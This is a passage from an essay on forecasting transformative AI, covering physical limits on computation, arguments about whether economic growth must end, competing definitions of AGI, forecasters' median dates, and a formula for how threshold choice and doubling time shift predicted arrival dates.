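Conventional chips will probably stop well short of that limit. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's energy to hold a bit reliably, and chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues simulated many combinations of plausible values for these energy uses and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. This is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, an older NVIDIA chip, and about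 340 times that of the Rubin data centre. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the H100 figure includes only the chip's own power and is converted from 16-bit operations.

According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled every two years. The table extends that trend into the future.

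| Ceiling on energy efficiency | Times the present level | Doublings left | Years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best conventional chip | 340 | 8.4 | 17 |
| Landauer's limit, 3,000 bits erased per operation | 8,300 | 13.0 | 26 |
| Landauer's limit, 30 bits erased per operation | 830,000 | 19.7 | 39 |

An earlier paper, *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), estimated that Landauer's limit was 15 to 60 years away, and less than 18 years away if every transistor on a chip discards a bit with each computation.

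None of these ceilings is final, because a computer doesn't have to erase bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps, whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs, as the physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. A computer that used only such steps could in principle run without producing heat, though correcting its errors would still take energy. Engineers have built small reversible circuits. Ho and colleagues left these out of their estimate, along with optical and analogue computers, because they would need a very different kind of chip, so the estimate is a ceiling for only one paradigm in Kurzweil's sense.

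Lloyd looked for a limit that no paradigm could pass. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least a time of πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A computer therefore can't perform more than

2E/πħ

operations per second. One kilogram of matter, converted entirely into energy, contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That is about 10³⁴ times the speed of one Rubin chip.

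Nobody is likely to build this computer. Its memory would resemble a plasma at a billion degrees, and even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about as much power as the Sun produces. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus, which could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He calculated that if Moore's law continued, which he thought highly unlikely, computers would need 250 years to reach the ultimate limit.

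The level Kurzweil chose for 2045 is 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000. If one calculation is a four-bit operation, the best conventional chips in Ho and colleagues' estimate would need 21 gigawatts to reach that speed, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost nearly $600 a second. Even at Landauer's limit, with 30 bits erased per operation, the machine would need 8.6 megawatts. Kurzweil's level is therefore physically possible, but an affordable computer of that speed would have to avoid erasing most of its bits. Kurzweil discussed reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, in his 2005 book, but he would need evidence that it will be ready in time.

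### Whether growth has to end

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a ceiling for technology as a whole. He defined technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that is feasible. But nobody knows what that maximum is, or how to combine control over disease and control over asteroids into one measure, so forecasters can't yet calculate what fraction of the maximum people have reached.

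In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky argues that there must be some ceiling, because present growth can't last. If the world economy grows by 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years and is 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without moving faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would reach the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

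He concludes that growth will stagnate, explode until it meets its limits, or collapse. An explosion would be short by historical standards. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20 years.

Some readers replied that the economy measures value, which can grow without more matter. In *This Can't Go On*, a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter found the link between GDP and atoms "a bit obscure". Karnofsky accepts the logic of this reply in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* and asks how much value people would have to create. He supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person for whom each second of a year is worth as much as the world's current annual output. At 2% annual growth, the economy would still pass that level in about 9,150 years.

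He wrote that a year has about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, which is ten times too many. Correcting this brings the date forward by little more than a century, so his conclusion still holds. He also grants that his argument is not a mathematical proof and that steady growth for 10,000 years is possible in theory. The argument is still a good one against expecting such growth, since the trend is only a couple of hundred years old.

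The physicist David Deutsch argues that progress is unbounded and need not end in catastrophe or completion, in a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that Brain Pickings quotes in a 2011 piece of the same name. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that only the laws of physics can stop people from creating knowledge, and that the world will never be perfected. The economist Paul Romer argues in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth* that every generation has underestimated how many ideas remain to be found, because possibilities multiply. For example, 100 ingredients can be combined in 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Most combinations are probably useless, though, and people still have to find the good ones.

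Deutsch and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to. Deutsch claims that progress need never stop, while Karnofsky argues that growth can't stay fast for thousands of years. Both can be right, because progress can be unbounded and still slow down. If the economy grew every year by 2% of today's output, it would never reach a ceiling, but after 8,200 years it would be only 165 times its present size.

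If Deutsch is right, progress has no final state to measure from. But people could still measure their distance from a particular goal, such as a cure for a disease.

The opposite mistake is to use a known ceiling to locate a threshold. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky describes a common reaction to his argument, which is to ask why a limit thousands of years away should matter today. The reaction is fair when the goal is to date a transformation, because a ceiling establishes only that the threshold isn't higher. Engineers can't calculate an aircraft's takeoff speed from the fact that nothing travels faster than light; they have to study its wings.

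### Three thresholds and their tests

Forecasters often use three thresholds: explosive economic growth, human-level performance across different kinds of work, and fully automated AI research. A threshold is useful only if people can tell when it has been crossed, and each of these needs a different test.

Explosive growth has the simplest test because governments already measure output. Nordhaus set the threshold at growth above 20% a year, which doubles an economy in less than four years. Karnofsky gives the example of an economy that doubles every year. A country can grow very fast while it recovers from a war, so a good test would require the whole world's output to pass its previous record and keep growing at the chosen rate for several years. Such a test measures the transformation itself, but only after it has started, so it gives no warning. The distance in years is also hard to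 calculate, because growth would have to rise almost sevenfold, from 3% a year to 20%, and the growth rate hasn't been doubling at any regular interval.

Human-level performance across work would give earlier notice. Nilsson's measure, the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, could serve as the test if testers fix the list of jobs in advance. Otherwise, if a job drops off the list because machines have completely taken it over, the share may fall even though the machines have improved.

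Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a single-task test. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe it, an AI system passes if it turns $100,000 into $1 million within several months. This is easy to score, but a system could pass through a lucky gamble, although repeated trials would remove most of the luck. Even with repeated trials, a capable system could fail because many others were competing for the same profits.

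Fully automated AI research is the narrowest of the three and the most closely tied to an intelligence explosion. A company could test it by withdrawing its researchers from one large project and letting AI systems choose the experiments, run them and judge the results. If the project's models kept improving as quickly as before without people stepping in, the AI systems would pass. A test on one project would give results sooner than economic statistics would, though outsiders would have to trust the company's records or send observers. Passing would not establish that progress will accelerate, because that also depends on how quickly research gets harder.

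A forecaster can't use a date for one threshold as a date for another. AI systems might automate AI research before robots can do most physical work. The world economy might then take years to respond, because people have to build factories and power stations.

### How the definition moves the date

The table gives median dates from several groups of forecasters. Each is the date by which the group's middle forecast, or its middle forecaster, puts the chance of arrival at 50%.

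| What has to happen | Forecasters | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| The first "general AI system" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
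| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Metaculus is a website that scores people's forecasts of events. The weaker of its two definitions consists mostly of tests an AI system can take on a screen. The fuller one also requires a robot to assemble a model car by following the instructions. Largely the same people answer both questions, so the difference in definitions probably explains most of the four-year gap.

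The Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's dates for AGI in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its definition of AGI is much more demanding, because one occupation in which good professionals still beat the machine is enough to delay the date. The median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (half of 80%), and the date with even odds is later.

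Different groups may disagree about technology as well as definitions, so the two researcher forecasts from 2023, which Aguilera Briones reports from the same survey, are more revealing. Machines that can do every task more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job, and the survey asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The two dates should therefore be close, but they are 69 years apart. Respondents asked about labour may have thought about whole occupations and the hardest parts of each. Changing the wording moved the date by far more than the five-year difference between the 2023 and 2026 surveys' dates for every task.

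Short definitions can leave important choices unstated. Aguilera Briones takes the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" and asks which humans it means, at which tasks, and with how much access and effort. An average adult can't translate Finnish or read an X-ray, so a machine could easily beat average adults at these tasks and still do worse than people trained for each one.

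### The distance formula

Suppose that a forecaster has chosen a measure, a threshold on it and a doubling time that stays constant. The remaining time is

time left = log₂(threshold / present level) × doubling time

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the present level. If the threshold is eight times the present level, three doublings remain, because log₂ 8 = 3.

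METR's time horizon provides a current example. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. If the present level is 16 hours and doubles every four months, a threshold of one work year, or 2,000 hours, is 125 times the present level, which is 7.0 doublings, or about 28 months. A threshold of three work years, or 6,000 hours, is 375 times the present level, which is 8.6 doublings, or about 34 months. Counting from the March test, the time horizon would reach these thresholds in July 2028 and January 2029.

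So a threefold disagreement about the threshold changes the predicted date by only about six months. This is the best reply to critics who say that nobody can call the singularity near without an exact end point.

The doubling time matters much more. The next table gives the wait in months for four thresholds and three doubling times, starting from 16 hours.

| Threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
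| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One work month (167 hours) | 14 | 24 | 41 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 28 | 49 | 84 |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 34 | 60 | 103 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 41 | 72 | 123 |

If the doubling time returns to seven months, as it was before the 2024 speedup, a one-year horizon takes 21 months longer to reach. That is a longer delay than raising the threshold tenfold would cause at the faster pace. For a measure that grows slowly, even a small error in the threshold matters a lot. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so a threefold error in the output threshold would move the date by 37 years.

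The present level is also uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. Every date in the example comes four months sooner if the model's real horizon was 32 hours, and four months later if it was 8 hours.

In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, lowered the threshold in his forecast of automated coding from a time horizon of three years to one year. With a doubling time of four months, this brings the date forward by the same six months. The success rate he requires at that horizon doesn't affect the size of the shift, because the formula uses only the ratio of three to one.

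But the success rate does affect the date. A model's horizon is shorter at 80% success than at 50%, because it has to be more reliable. Suppose the 80% horizon is a fifth as long. A forecaster who states the threshold at 80% but starts from the 50% horizon then leaves out 2.3 doublings, or about nine months, which is a bigger error than confusing a one-year horizon with a three-year one.

### When the formula fails

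The formula always gives a date, even when there is no reason to believe it. One cause of an unfounded date is the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to the goal. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI for decades, described the fallacy in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He quoted his brother Stuart, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

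The formula would lead to this mistake. Suppose that a monkey has climbed 10 metres and that the record doubles every year. The moon is 384,000 kilometres away, which is about 25 doublings, so the formula predicts that the monkey will arrive in about 25 years. Height is the right measure, since it is what separates the monkey from the moon, and the early data may fit the formula perfectly. But climbing trees stops working at the top of the tallest tree, and no one could learn from the record of climbs that a rocket is necessary.

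Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie made a similar argument about AI in *Toward the Starting Line* (2017). They thought that researchers were still behind the starting line for AGI and would not reach it by gradually improving existing methods, without a conceptual leap. They listed computer vision and natural language understanding among the core problems that those methods could not solve. AI systems have since become very good at both, largely through methods that developed from the deep learning of the time. This is evidence that gradual improvement could go further than Alpcan and colleagues believed, though it doesn't prove that gradual improvement can go all the way to AGI.

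The measure may also leave out the missing ability. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By NVIDIA's figures, a single Rubin chip already performs more than three times as many four-bit operations per second. The chip costs far more than $1,000, but a company can easily afford one, and it doesn't think like a person by itself. A forecaster who measured only computing speed would have reported that the distance had fallen to zero, when the remaining distance was in software.

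A third problem is that people may learn more about the goal as they approach it. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay by Steve Newman, argues that people discover the full size of some problems only by solving parts of them. His main example is self-driving cars. Engineers couldn't find out how the cars would handle emergency crews until the cars drove safely enough to encounter them on the road. Few people expected pranksters to stop the cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, or a car to drive into wet concrete. Engineers seemed to discover new problems almost as fast as they solved the known ones.

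The formula can include this effect. Let d be the doubling time of the ability and D the time in which the estimated threshold doubles. The gap then closes more slowly:

time left = log₂(threshold / present level) / (1/d − 1/D)

In the time horizon example, d is four months and the threshold is 2,000 hours. If people's estimate of the threshold doubles every eight months, the wait grows from 28 months to 56. If it doubles every four months, the wait never ends, because the threshold rises as fast as the ability. Nobody has measured this doubling time, D, for AGI, so the corrected formula is mainly useful for testing how much a forecast depends on assuming a fixed threshold.

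Newman's essay has had a mixed record. He listed long, creative work with many revisions among the things AI couldn't do, and doubted that larger versions of the language models of 2023 would overcome this. Time horizons have since risen from a few minutes to at least 16 hours, though new training methods contributed as well as larger models. The time-horizon measure therefore turned out to capture part of the ability to do long tasks. Self-driving cars also seemed to get further away for years, but Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities.

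But his warning about impressive results that don't generalise still applies, even to tests designed to avoid the problem. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules players have to work out for themselves, so memorised knowledge gives little help. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can remember. The same model scored 99.9% on another harness, which used memory features designed by OpenAI. It was therefore either 37.3 or 0.1 percentage points from a perfect score, depending on the harness.

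OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, and ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. These statements are consistent, because a high score shows that a system can learn this kind of game, which is one part of what people mean by general intelligence. A forecaster who had defined AGI as a score of 99% would have to accept that it had arrived, at least on one harness, while a forecaster who took the score only as a sign of progress would still need to find out what else was missing.

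### When revising a test is learning

Alpcan and colleagues repeat a joke that a problem stops being of interest to AGI as soon as AI solves it. Critics of AI can dismiss solved problems in this way to avoid ever admitting they were wrong. Newman gives a more sympathetic explanation. People once assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess, because the only chess players they knew were people. Then programmers wrote strong chess programs that searched through possible moves and could do little else. Until someone had built such a program, people could reasonably be unsure whether one was possible.

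The chess case suggests how to distinguish learning from moving the goal. The critics could name an ability that the machine clearly lacked, such as holding a conversation, and explain how it passed the test without that ability. Someone who rejects a test after a machine has passed it, but can't identify anything the machine fails to do, has only changed their demand without learning anything new about intelligence.

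Stating in advance what a pass would mean also helps. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer design tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, ARC Prize can replace a test that AI has passed without changing the goal, which was always to run out of such tasks. However, nobody can put a number on the threshold. A forecaster can measure how long AI takes to pass each new test, but can't know how many more tests people will be able to invent.

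Revisions can also make a threshold easier to reach. A company might relax its definition of AGI to announce a success, or tighten it to escape a legal duty. Aguilera Briones suggests asking who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change it. These questions help people notice when someone has a motive to revise a definition, though they don't show whether the definition is right. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one deserves the same scrutiny as a critic's new demand. He should be able to say what he learned about the work that makes a shorter horizon sufficient.

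Forecasters should judge old predictions by the old test, whatever the reason for revising it. If an AI system meets Metaculus's weaker definition in 2028, the people who predicted that date were right, even if everyone agrees by then that the system isn't AGI. They can then make a new prediction for the new threshold, and readers can see how much of the change in date came from the technology and how much from the definition.
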